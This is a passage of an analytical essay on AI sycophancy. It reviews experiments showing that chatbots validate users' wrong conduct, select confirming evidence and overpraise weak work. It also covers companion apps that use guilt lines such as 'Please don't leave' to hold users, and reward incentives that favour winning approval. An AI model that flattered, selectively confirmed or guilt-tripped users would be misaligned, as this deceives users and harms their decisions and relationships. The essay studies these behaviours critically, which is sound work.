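The best evidence that chatbots mislead people comes from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Some participants received replies that endorsed what they had done in a conflict with another person, and others received disapproving replies.

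In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being in one of four situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. In study 3, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

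The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after validating replies than after disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| 2b: imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
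| 3: real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

If the forum's readers were right, the validated participants in the first two studies formed something close to a false belief. This supports the view that flattery manipulates by trickery, although the belief concerns their conduct rather than their talents. Study 3 is more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody knew who had been at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the disapproving chatbot was the one that misled them.

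The experiments also compared validation only with disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. (The disapproving model had instructions to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.) We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from validation making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure.

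Study 2a is the most useful of the three for separating trickery from warmth. Cheng and colleagues wrote the validating and disapproving replies in two styles, one warm, informal and human-like, the other neutral and machine-like. Whether the reply endorsed the person's actions affected how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict, but the style had no significant effect on either. If validation changed these judgements by making people fond of the chatbot, the warm replies should have changed them more.

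Study 2a shows that a friendly tone adds little to the effect of telling users they were right. But a reply can be friendly and sympathetic without complimenting anyone, so the study does not show whether telling users how wise or brave they are would have an effect.

In study 2b, participants trusted the reply more if they thought a person had written it, but validation influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. So people can trust a source less and still be persuaded by it that they behaved well. Validation had a stronger effect on participants who thought the source was objective. Many participants called the validating models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

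This fits the earlier suggestion that a trickery account should rest mainly on what the target believes about the speaker. A user who thinks an impartial judge has sided with him has good reason to feel vindicated. He would have much less reason if he knew that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases where the forum's readers had found the poster at fault. However, Cheng and colleagues did not assign anyone to see the source as objective, and the people who saw it that way may have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

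The validating replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Noggle would call this misdirected attention, since users can neglect the other person's feelings without believing anything false about them. This may help explain why about 75 percent of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who had read validating ones.

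### Facts, validation and self-image

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, came closer to the usual idea of what flattery does. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked briefly with chatbots about political questions such as gun control. Some chatbots were told to affirm the participant's views and others to challenge them. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, the first experiment also included a chatbot with no special instructions and one that just talked about owning cats and dogs.

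Participants who had talked with an affirming chatbot were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They also became about 4 percentage points more certain of their political views, and those views became about 2.7 points more extreme. These changes are small, but they followed a short conversation. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the affirming chatbots may have been more sycophantic than the ones people ordinarily use.

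The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation. Some of the affirming and challenging chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that people's attitudes became more extreme after talking with an affirming chatbot than after talking with a challenging one, but only if the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation.

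So the two mechanisms seem to have had different effects. One-sided facts changed what people thought about gun control, which supports the trickery explanation, and validation made the conversation pleasant, which supports the warmth explanation. It is less clear which mechanism inflated users' self-ratings. Validation seems more likely, because facts about gun control don't imply anything about the user's empathy. But someone who hears facts that support his opinion may also conclude that he was clever to hold it.

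Participants also thought the affirming chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, although Rathje and colleagues had instructed both to take a side. This is another mistake about the speaker, and it would make users less likely to correct for flattery.

### Agreement as a biased sample

A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) how this could happen even to a user who is not vain and does not wish to hear that he is right. They treat a sycophantic chatbot as one that chooses examples to fit whatever the user already thinks.

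Suppose a user knows that the sequence 2-4-6 obeys a hidden rule. He thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers", and he mentions the first to a chatbot. Suppose also that one in ten of the possible even-number sequences goes up by two. If he believes the chatbot picks its examples at random from the sequences that obey the rule, then 8-10-12 is ten times as likely to come up under the narrow rule as under the broad one. One such example should therefore raise his confidence in the narrow rule from 50 to 91 percent, and a second should raise it to 99 percent.

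He has reasoned correctly from a false assumption. The chatbot chose 8-10-12 because he had mentioned the narrow rule, and it would have done the same if that rule were wrong. If the broad rule is the true one, nine out of ten random examples would have shown him his mistake. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that such users each become surer of whichever guess they named, but on average their beliefs get no closer to the truth. Lee makes a similar mistake when he assumes Dana is selective, though she praises nearly every report.

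Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to work out a rule about sets of three numbers from examples supplied by a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each example, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
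|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instructions did about as badly as the one with instructions to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule about five times as often, but they also became much less confident. (They were more likely to leave before giving a final rating as well, which makes their change in confidence less certain.)

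The experiment came closest to praise in a fifth condition, where the chatbot had instructions to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to show. About 12 percent of these participants found the rule, which was not noticeably fewer than with the chatbot's usual behaviour.

The main comparison therefore concerns selected evidence, but selective praise can mislead in the same way. If Lee asks a chatbot for comments and it lists four real strengths of his report, he may assume these are a fair sample of what a reader would notice. If the chatbot left out five weaknesses to please him, he will think too highly of the report even though every comment was true.

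Flattering language does not always mislead people. Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The model used flattering language and favoured considerations that supported people's initial leanings, but on average its advice moved them away from those leanings. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed did not expect this. Perhaps even a biased selection included points people had not thought of. Like study 2a, the experiment suggests that a chatbot's content affects people's decisions more than its tone does.

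### Do compliments make users like and trust a chatbot?

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied compliments and agreement separately. 224 Americans each discussed driverless cars with one of four GPT-4o chatbots. Two adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, and the other two continued to give both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and used praise such as "That's an excellent point!", while the other was neutral and avoided praise.

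Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a sociable human being, which participants rated at 4.10 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.56 for the neutral chatbots. Participants who felt this more strongly trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model's praise produces warmth.

But compliments also made agreement look suspicious. The next table shows how authentic each chatbot seemed, again on a 7-point scale.

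| | With compliments | Without compliments |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the participant's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Gives both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Of the four chatbots, the one that praised people while agreeing with everything seemed the least genuine, and one participant compared it to a "yes man". The one that agreed without praise seemed the most genuine, although it too had changed its opinion to match the user's. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in study 2a, where validating replies increased people's trust in the model's integrity less when they were also warm.

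Praise may make some users harder to mislead, because it is easier to notice than a quiet change of opinion. In the driverless car experiment, participants' attitudes to the cars did not change overall. In an exploratory analysis of participants who began with a positive or negative opinion, about 73 percent of those whose chatbot agreed without compliments kept or strengthened that opinion, compared with 68 percent of those whose chatbot also praised them. The difference is small, but it does not suggest that compliments made the agreement more persuasive.

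This experiment warrants caution. The complimentary chatbots were less formal as well as more flattering, and one of their suggested phrases was "You're absolutely right!", which is agreement as much as praise. Participants also barely noticed the difference, rating the complimentary chatbots at 4.97 for warmth and compliments and the neutral ones at 4.81, so stronger praise might have had larger effects.

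In experiments by Chai and colleagues, consumers were less suspicious of flattery from service robots than from people, and users of language models may react the same way. But the researchers distinguished flattery from praise, and consumers preferred to hear praise from people, whose motives seemed kind. A robot's praise seemed to have no motive, so it lacked the goodwill that makes a colleague's compliment worth having.

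In Chai and colleagues' study of shop robots, drawing attention to a robot's thought processes changed what consumers thought about its motives and made them favour praise over flattery more strongly. Giving the robots a more human appearance did not change what consumers thought about their motives. The study did not test language models, but it could be relevant to chatbots that show users some of their reasoning before they answer. A user who read that the model had decided to open with a compliment would probably enjoy the compliment less.

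People who read someone else's conversation with a chatbot do not find flattery appealing. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked people to read such conversations and rate the chatbot. They measured obsequiousness with three statements, including one that the chatbot showed excessive flattery. In two studies of almost 300 people each, readers who found the chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and were less inclined to use it themselves. Those who thought it was excited to talk to the user trusted it more. But Vonk's experiments suggest that these readers would have judged the flattery less harshly if it had been about them.

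Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes research by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people preferred the more personable AI agents but were more likely to obey the ones that sounded robotic. If this also applies to chatbots, a model that users like may influence their decisions less than a dull one that seems objective.

Warmth could still mislead users indirectly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* cites research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic, especially when users expressed vulnerability. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* measures sycophancy as agreement with users' incorrect beliefs, such as a wrong answer to a factual question. A warm tone may add little to the effect of a validating reply, as in study 2a, but training a model to be warm may also make it validate people more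 often.

### What could a user owe a chatbot?

Praise can put pressure on people by making them feel indebted, but it is not obvious what a user could owe a chatbot or how he could return the favor. If a colleague praises Lee's report, he can compliment her work or take one of her shifts. He can't take a shift for a chatbot. The chatbot may suggest another question, and the app may ask him to rate the reply or pay for a subscription, but he can ignore all of these without offending anybody.

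However, people can feel indebted without good reason. Fogg and Nass found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them, even though a computer, like a chatbot, has no use for gratitude. But that experiment tested whether people return practical help, and praise is a much smaller benefit. In later experiments by Grant and colleagues, compliments increased compliance if people had been thinking about reciprocity, but the feedback supposedly came from another person.

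Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, studied why people help chatbots. Their 244 participants labelled images with a chatbot that was right about the first 12 and wrong about the remaining 8. The chatbot then apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better. It never complimented the participants. They were more willing to comfort it and help it improve if it had a human-like identity or expressed emotion. They said this was because they felt for the chatbot or because it seemed human, so they were acting out of sympathy rather than repaying a favour.

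We can learn even less about obligation from the experiments on agreement and validation, since hardly any of them included a request that the user could refuse. Sun and Wang did measure reactance, the irritation and resistance that people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Compliments did not significantly change it, but chatbots that kept giving both sides produced more of it than chatbots that agreed. So the participants do not seem to have felt pushed by praise, though a person can feel indebted without being irritated.

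A direct test would not be hard to run. A chatbot could praise some users' work and give others neutral comments. Half of each group would then get a request from the same chatbot, and half from a different one, to spend ten minutes on a dull task that would help improve the chatbot making the request. If praise only put people in a good mood, praised users should help either chatbot more than the other users do. If they helped more only when the chatbot that had praised them asked, the cause would be liking or a sense of debt, and the researchers could separate these by asking users how uncomfortable it felt to refuse.

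### Coming back and missing a model

In the experiments on quarrels, participants who had received validating replies said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again for similar questions than those who had received disapproving ones. People also return to cafés with pleasant staff without being pressured to, so an intention to return is evidence of pressure only if staying away would make users feel worse than if they had never started using the model. Cheng and colleagues did not test that.

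Extravagant praise may also keep conversations going. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of how chatbots might contribute to delusions, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions or attributed grand significance to the user. This is a correlation, so the praise may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted more of it.

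Some users become so attached to a model that they suffer when they lose access to it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Such attachment can begin quickly. To measure emotional trust, Sun and Wang asked participants, after a chat of about six minutes, whether they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use the chatbot. Compliments raised emotional trust by making the chatbot seem more sociable.

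The protests over the loss of GPT-4o are good evidence that users felt warmly toward the model, but poor evidence that they felt they owed it anything, since people can miss something they valued without feeling indebted to it. The protests also do not show that praise caused the attachment, which could also have come from GPT-4o's familiar manner and the habits people had built around it. Strong attachment does make a model harder to leave, however, and a company could use that to put pressure on its users.

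### Guilt when the user says goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, already try to make it uncomfortable to leave. Many companion apps make more money the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye to chatbots in about 12 to 23 percent of conversations on three platforms, and more often in longer ones. The researchers then examined how popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. In 37 percent of cases, the app used one of six tactics to keep the user talking, such as trying to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?") or mentioning a selfie that the user had not yet seen.

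A guilt appeal fits the strict definition of pressure because it makes leaving more unpleasant. It does not require praise, since the user feels he is letting the chatbot down because it has presented itself as hurt, and he need not think any better of himself. The selfie is closer to enticement, since it gives the user something to stay for and leaves him no worse off if he goes.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues found that such messages increased people's activity after they said goodbye, such as writing further messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. Anger among people who felt that the chatbot was trying to control them also explained it, so some of the extra messages may have come from users who stayed to object. The tactics also made people more likely to call the app manipulative and to say they would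 stop using it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

Praise had neither of these effects in the driverless car experiment. Compliments did not significantly increase irritation, and they made people keener to use the chatbot again by making it seem more sociable. But an app can combine flattery with pressure in one message. One example from De Freitas and colleagues is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." The app first tells the user how important he is, then makes him responsible for what happens if he goes.

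## Can a language model's praise be manipulation without a motive?

Companies that run companion apps have an obvious reason to stop people from leaving. It is less obvious what reason a chatbot could have for telling Lee that his report is excellent. Flattery is defined by its aim, so if a chatbot has no aim, its praise isn't flattery, however lavish and undeserved. But researchers disagree about whether language models have aims.

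The philosophers Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, say that AIs are so far not aware of anything. For them, calling a chatbot sycophantic describes its behaviour, not its character. Yet they also call sycophancy an "algorithmic vice", and Aristotle, on whom they draw, considers a vice a settled state of character. Perhaps they mean only that a chatbot behaves as a person with that vice would. That leaves open whether such behaviour can manipulate anyone if the chatbot has nothing like the person's motive.

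### The flatterer and the obsequious person

A chatbot that gains nothing from its praise sounds more like Aristotle's obsequious person, who has no end in view, than like his flatterer, who seeks an advantage. But it is a poor match for the obsequious flatterer Eylon and Heyd describe, who feels the distance between himself and a superior and hopes that enough praise will make them friends. Eylon and Heyd compare him to a dog and the manipulative flatterer to a snake. They think the snake makes us indignant, while the dog arouses aversion and some pity because he is so needy and has so little self-respect. As far as anyone can tell, a chatbot doesn't crave a user's friendship or lose self-respect by giving compliments.

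Plato's idea of flattery assumes even less about the flatterer's mind. Eylon and Heyd explain that flattery in the *Gorgias* proceeds by guesswork, because it aims to please without any knowledge of what is good. They add that Plato's bakers, and perhaps even his orators, may not realise that their trade is at all shameful. Training a model on people's approval is rather like this, since it is a way of guessing what people will like.

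Turner and Eisikovits apply Aristotle's distinction to chatbots in an academic paper, but accounts of their view differ. According to *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), an online summary of the paper, the AI is obsequious and the companies that profit from it are the flatterers. Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, a notice of a talk by Turner, instead describes AI sycophancy as capable of both obsequiousness and flattery. Any flattery is the company's doing if a chatbot can only be obsequious, but if the chatbot itself can flatter, the view needs an explanation of what advantage it seeks.

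Eylon and Heyd remark in a footnote that a flatterer who is unaware of his own reasons is as unreliable as one who knows them. A chatbot can be just as unreliable, but the unaware flatterer still has reasons, even if he has hidden them from himself. The remark therefore shows that praise can be counterfeit without conscious scheming, but not that it can be manipulative without any motive.

### If there is no intention, is there only a faulty reading?

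One answer is that a chatbot's praise may mislead Lee but can't manipulate him. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) sets out a definition of Noggle's that can support this answer. On this definition, manipulation must be intentional, and the influencer must endorse the norms she moves her target away from. A chatbot that has no intentions and endorses nothing does not meet these conditions. Werner also finds it unclear how far Noggle requires the influencer to see things from the other person's side. Any such requirement would be a further reason to exclude chatbots.

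On this view, a chatbot that overrates Lee's report is like a bathroom scale that reads three kilos light. The scale pleases and misinforms its owner, and the manufacturer should fix it, but it hasn't flattered him. This view doesn't free anyone from blame. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems whatever we decide about their systems' intentions.

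The comparison to a faulty scale fails in one respect. A faulty scale makes the same error whoever stands on it, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that all four of their models overpraised more often when the user added "What do you think?" If a scale gave lower readings to people who seemed anxious about their weight, we would suspect more than a mechanical fault.

Some researchers also define intention in a way that doesn't require a mind. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. One of the definitions they review, by Hal Ashton, requires that the system have alternatives, be able to observe whether the intended result occurs, foresee that its action will cause that result, and benefit from it.

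A chatbot that praises Lee's report meets the first condition, because it could have criticised the report. It often meets the second, because Lee types his thanks. Foresight is harder to establish. If asked, a chatbot could probably predict that a compliment will please him, but this wouldn't show that the prediction helped produce the compliment. The last condition is the least clear, since it is hard to say what would benefit a model whose training is over. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to check without access to a system's goals and its picture of the world, and nobody can read these directly from a language model.

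So the same chatbot might intend its praise in one conversation but not in another. If the reasoning that a model wrote out before answering included the thought that Lee would approve of the reply more if it opened with a compliment, it would be difficult to maintain that there was no intention in this sense. If the compliment appeared only because people who give feedback usually begin with one, the comparison with a faulty scale would be much fairer. (An intention may not be necessary in any case. Klenk holds that his account of manipulation as negligent influence explains how people can manipulate unintentionally.)

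### Praise that training selected

Another answer is to use the incentives created by a model's training as a substitute for motive. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. They represent these incentives with diagrams whose arrows run from cause to effect. A system has an incentive to influence a feature of a person if a path of arrows runs from the system's actions, through that feature, to its reward.

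If the reward depends on how highly Lee rates a reply, a model can earn it by helping him improve his report or by convincing him that the report is already excellent. Either kind of reply can please him just as much and get the same rating, so training on ratings does not by itself favour the honest one. Carroll and colleagues think that without constraints, a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win approval "by any means possible".

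Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and males pollinate them while trying to mate. Biologists call this deception, although an orchid has no plans. The term applies because earlier orchids that fooled more wasps left more seed. Similarly, a chatbot might praise Lee because praise pleased people in the past, even if nothing in the chatbot aims to please Lee now.

Carroll and colleagues do not think an incentive is enough for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on an incentive, for lack of data or training. It may also produce something manipulative once, while trying out replies at random, and they think a definition that counted such an accident would be too lax. An incentive is not necessary either, because a model can pick up manipulative language by imitating novels and other human writing. They therefore treat incentives as one of four things to examine, along with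 intent, covertness and harm.

Another problem with treating praise as manipulative because it wins approval is that honest praise wins approval too. If a chatbot tells Lee, correctly, that his summary is clear, he will probably like the reply, and training will favour it because he does. An honest teacher whose pupils like her would look just as bad by this standard. We could instead say that training has selected manipulative praise if it has favoured praise that pleases people whether or not they deserve it.

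As with Dana, the question is whether the chatbot would have given the praise even if it were false. Researchers can test this without settling whether a chatbot has motives, by giving it good and bad work and comparing its replies. When Vennemeyer and colleagues did this, the models' praise rose far less from bad work to good than the praise users deserved. In this respect, the models resembled the unscrupulous Dana more than the scrupulous one.

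The period over which training optimises also matters. If people rate one reply at a time, training can favour a compliment that pleases them now, but not a plan to make them dependent over several months. Carroll and colleagues point out that optimising over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. They add that repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system that recommends videos and posts can push it towards long-term strategies that raise profits, even if its designers only ever optimise short-term measures. A company that always released whichever chatbot kept the most subscribers could select for praise that brings people back, even if nobody had decided that the chatbot should flatter.

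### Is the company the flatterer?

The company behind a chatbot does have something to gain from its praise. Eisikovits and Turner argue that sycophancy makes a chatbot more likable, so people are more likely to keep using it and perhaps to tell it more about themselves. Cheng and colleagues conclude that users' preference for sycophantic replies gives developers a reason to keep chatbots sycophantic. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* describes sycophancy as a design decision that companies make for profit, since the technology doesn't require it.

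If so, a chatbot is like the department store's leaflet in Chan and Sengupta's experiments. The store, not the leaflet, wanted to sell clothes, and the store was the flatterer even though it had never met the people whose sense of style it praised. Likewise, the company behind a chatbot could be flattering Lee even though it has never heard of him or his report.

However, a store's leaflet has a writer who means its compliments to sell clothes, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote the compliment about Lee's report. Calling sycophancy a "design decision" is also too strong for at least some cases. Eisikovits and Turner themselves trace it partly to the human writing that models learn from and partly to the people who rate replies. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training can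 inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the company's written rules, and that the company treats this as a serious bug.

Whether a company is flattering its users therefore depends largely on what it does once it knows that its model overpraises bad work. If it keeps the model as it is because praised customers renew their subscriptions, it is using praise to get something from them, much as Dana does. If it never tests for overpraise because it would rather not know, it is better described as reckless, which Baron thinks is enough for manipulation when a person is intent on getting her way. A company that corrects the problem and loses some subscriptions as a result is not flattering its users, even though its chatbot misled people before the correction.

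The company's motives help us decide how much to blame it, but they don't explain what the praise does to Lee. Anyone can download certain models and run them at home. Lee could get the same compliment from one of these, and the company would earn nothing and never know that he had asked. He would be as wrong about his report as if he had paid for a subscription.

A company can also be responsible for harm without being a flatterer, just as a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous ladder without intending to hurt anyone. Eisikovits and Turner suggest that courts could hold AI developers liable for harm traceable to sycophancy, much as courts are considering whether social media companies are liable for addictive design.

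### Four replies to a business plan

Suppose Lee is tired of weekend shifts and wants to open a café. He has found a good site and costed the equipment carefully, but his sales forecast is a guess and he has forgotten to budget for staff. He shows the plan to a chatbot and asks what it thinks.

The chatbot might say that the plan is outstanding and ready for investors. If Lee believes this, he has a false belief about the plan and probably also a false belief that the chatbot assessed it fairly. The praise therefore has the effect of trickery. It puts no pressure on him, because it asks him for nothing. By Hanna's objective standard, Lee's false belief is the kind of fault that trickery requires. By Noggle's standard, we would also have to know whether the chatbot in some sense rated the plan lower than it said. Someone could investigate this by giving it the same plan in a new conversation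 and saying that a rival wrote it. If the chatbot mentioned the missing wages this time, it was able to find the fault but left it out for the plan's author. If it called the rival's plan outstanding too, it might only be bad at assessing café plans. If Lee laughed at the compliment and thought no better of his plan, there would be neither trickery nor pressure.

The model might instead praise only the site and the equipment costs, and all of that praise would be true. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that people have applied the term "sycophancy" to withholding corrective feedback as well as to excessive praise and agreement with false claims. True statements can also manipulate. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes that really happened. Lee asked for an opinion of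 the whole plan, so he may take the silence about wages for approval, as he might with a list of only his report's strengths. The effect is trickery, again without pressure. It would not be trickery if he had asked only which parts to keep, because he could then infer nothing from the silence.

A third possible reply praises the site and the costings, then says that the forecast has no basis and that the plan leaves out staff. This reply involves neither trickery nor pressure, even if training favoured it because people like to hear something nice before criticism. But criticism could itself be a trick if it drew attention away from more serious faults. A chatbot that called the forecast excellent but suggested a more readable font would seem frank, and Lee might trust its praise more as a result. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the reply mentioned the most important faults.

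Finally, the chatbot might tell Lee that he has the instincts of a born founder, and that a plan this good deserves the premium subscription. This is the closest of the four to Dana's request, because somebody gains if he says yes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. It cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. Lee can see the offer, but he may not realise that the compliment is there to sell it.

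The false praise is trickery if he believes it and subscribes because of it. It puts little or no pressure on him, since he can close the offer without disappointing anyone. If the chatbot added that it had been looking forward to building the café with him and would hate to stop now, he might feel guilty about refusing, which would add pressure to the trickery.

The main question is why the praise and the offer appeared together. The app might show the same offer after every reply, including harsh ones, in which case the compliment would not be part of the sale. That would be like version D, where Dana would have praised the report anyway. But if the company had told the model to compliment people before mentioning the subscription, the puzzle about motive would largely disappear, because a person would have written that instruction to make money.

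### The rules that developers write for their models

In its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. It lists avoiding sycophancy, along with honesty and objectivity, among its defaults, which users and developers can change. A user can therefore ask for uncritical encouragement, and one who does is unlikely to mistake it for an assessment.

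In the passage on manipulation in its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. This applies to a propagandist who uses a chatbot to influence voters, but not obviously to a chatbot that overpraises a café plan without being told to.

OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a user's assumption that his forecast is sound. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement of a larger revision on 29 October. That revision reorganised the guidance around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Undeserved praise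 conflicts with honesty on any reading, and it may also conflict with human agency if Lee gives up his job because of it.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 deals more directly with flattery and manipulation by the model itself. It asks Claude not to flatter people, and not to try to increase their engagement or reliance as an end in itself. It also asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and to appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The false praise in the first reply breaks the rule against flattery whether or not the chatbot has a motive. The remark about a born founder arguably breaks the rule about emotional appeals too, because Lee's pride in his instincts is irrelevant to whether he needs a subscription.

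These documents state what the companies want, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet follow its rules perfectly. The documents still affect how we should judge the companies, because a written rule against sycophancy is some evidence that a company did not intend its model to flatter. Such a rule also makes it harder for the company to say later that it had never thought about the problem.

Anthropic also tells Claude that if it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the disclosure test for instrumental praise. The test works well for Dana, who knows why she walked over to Lee's desk, but it is less useful for a flatterer who is unaware of his own reasons. A model may have no access to the fact that its training favoured compliments, so it could comfortably tell Lee that it praised his plan because the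 plan was good.
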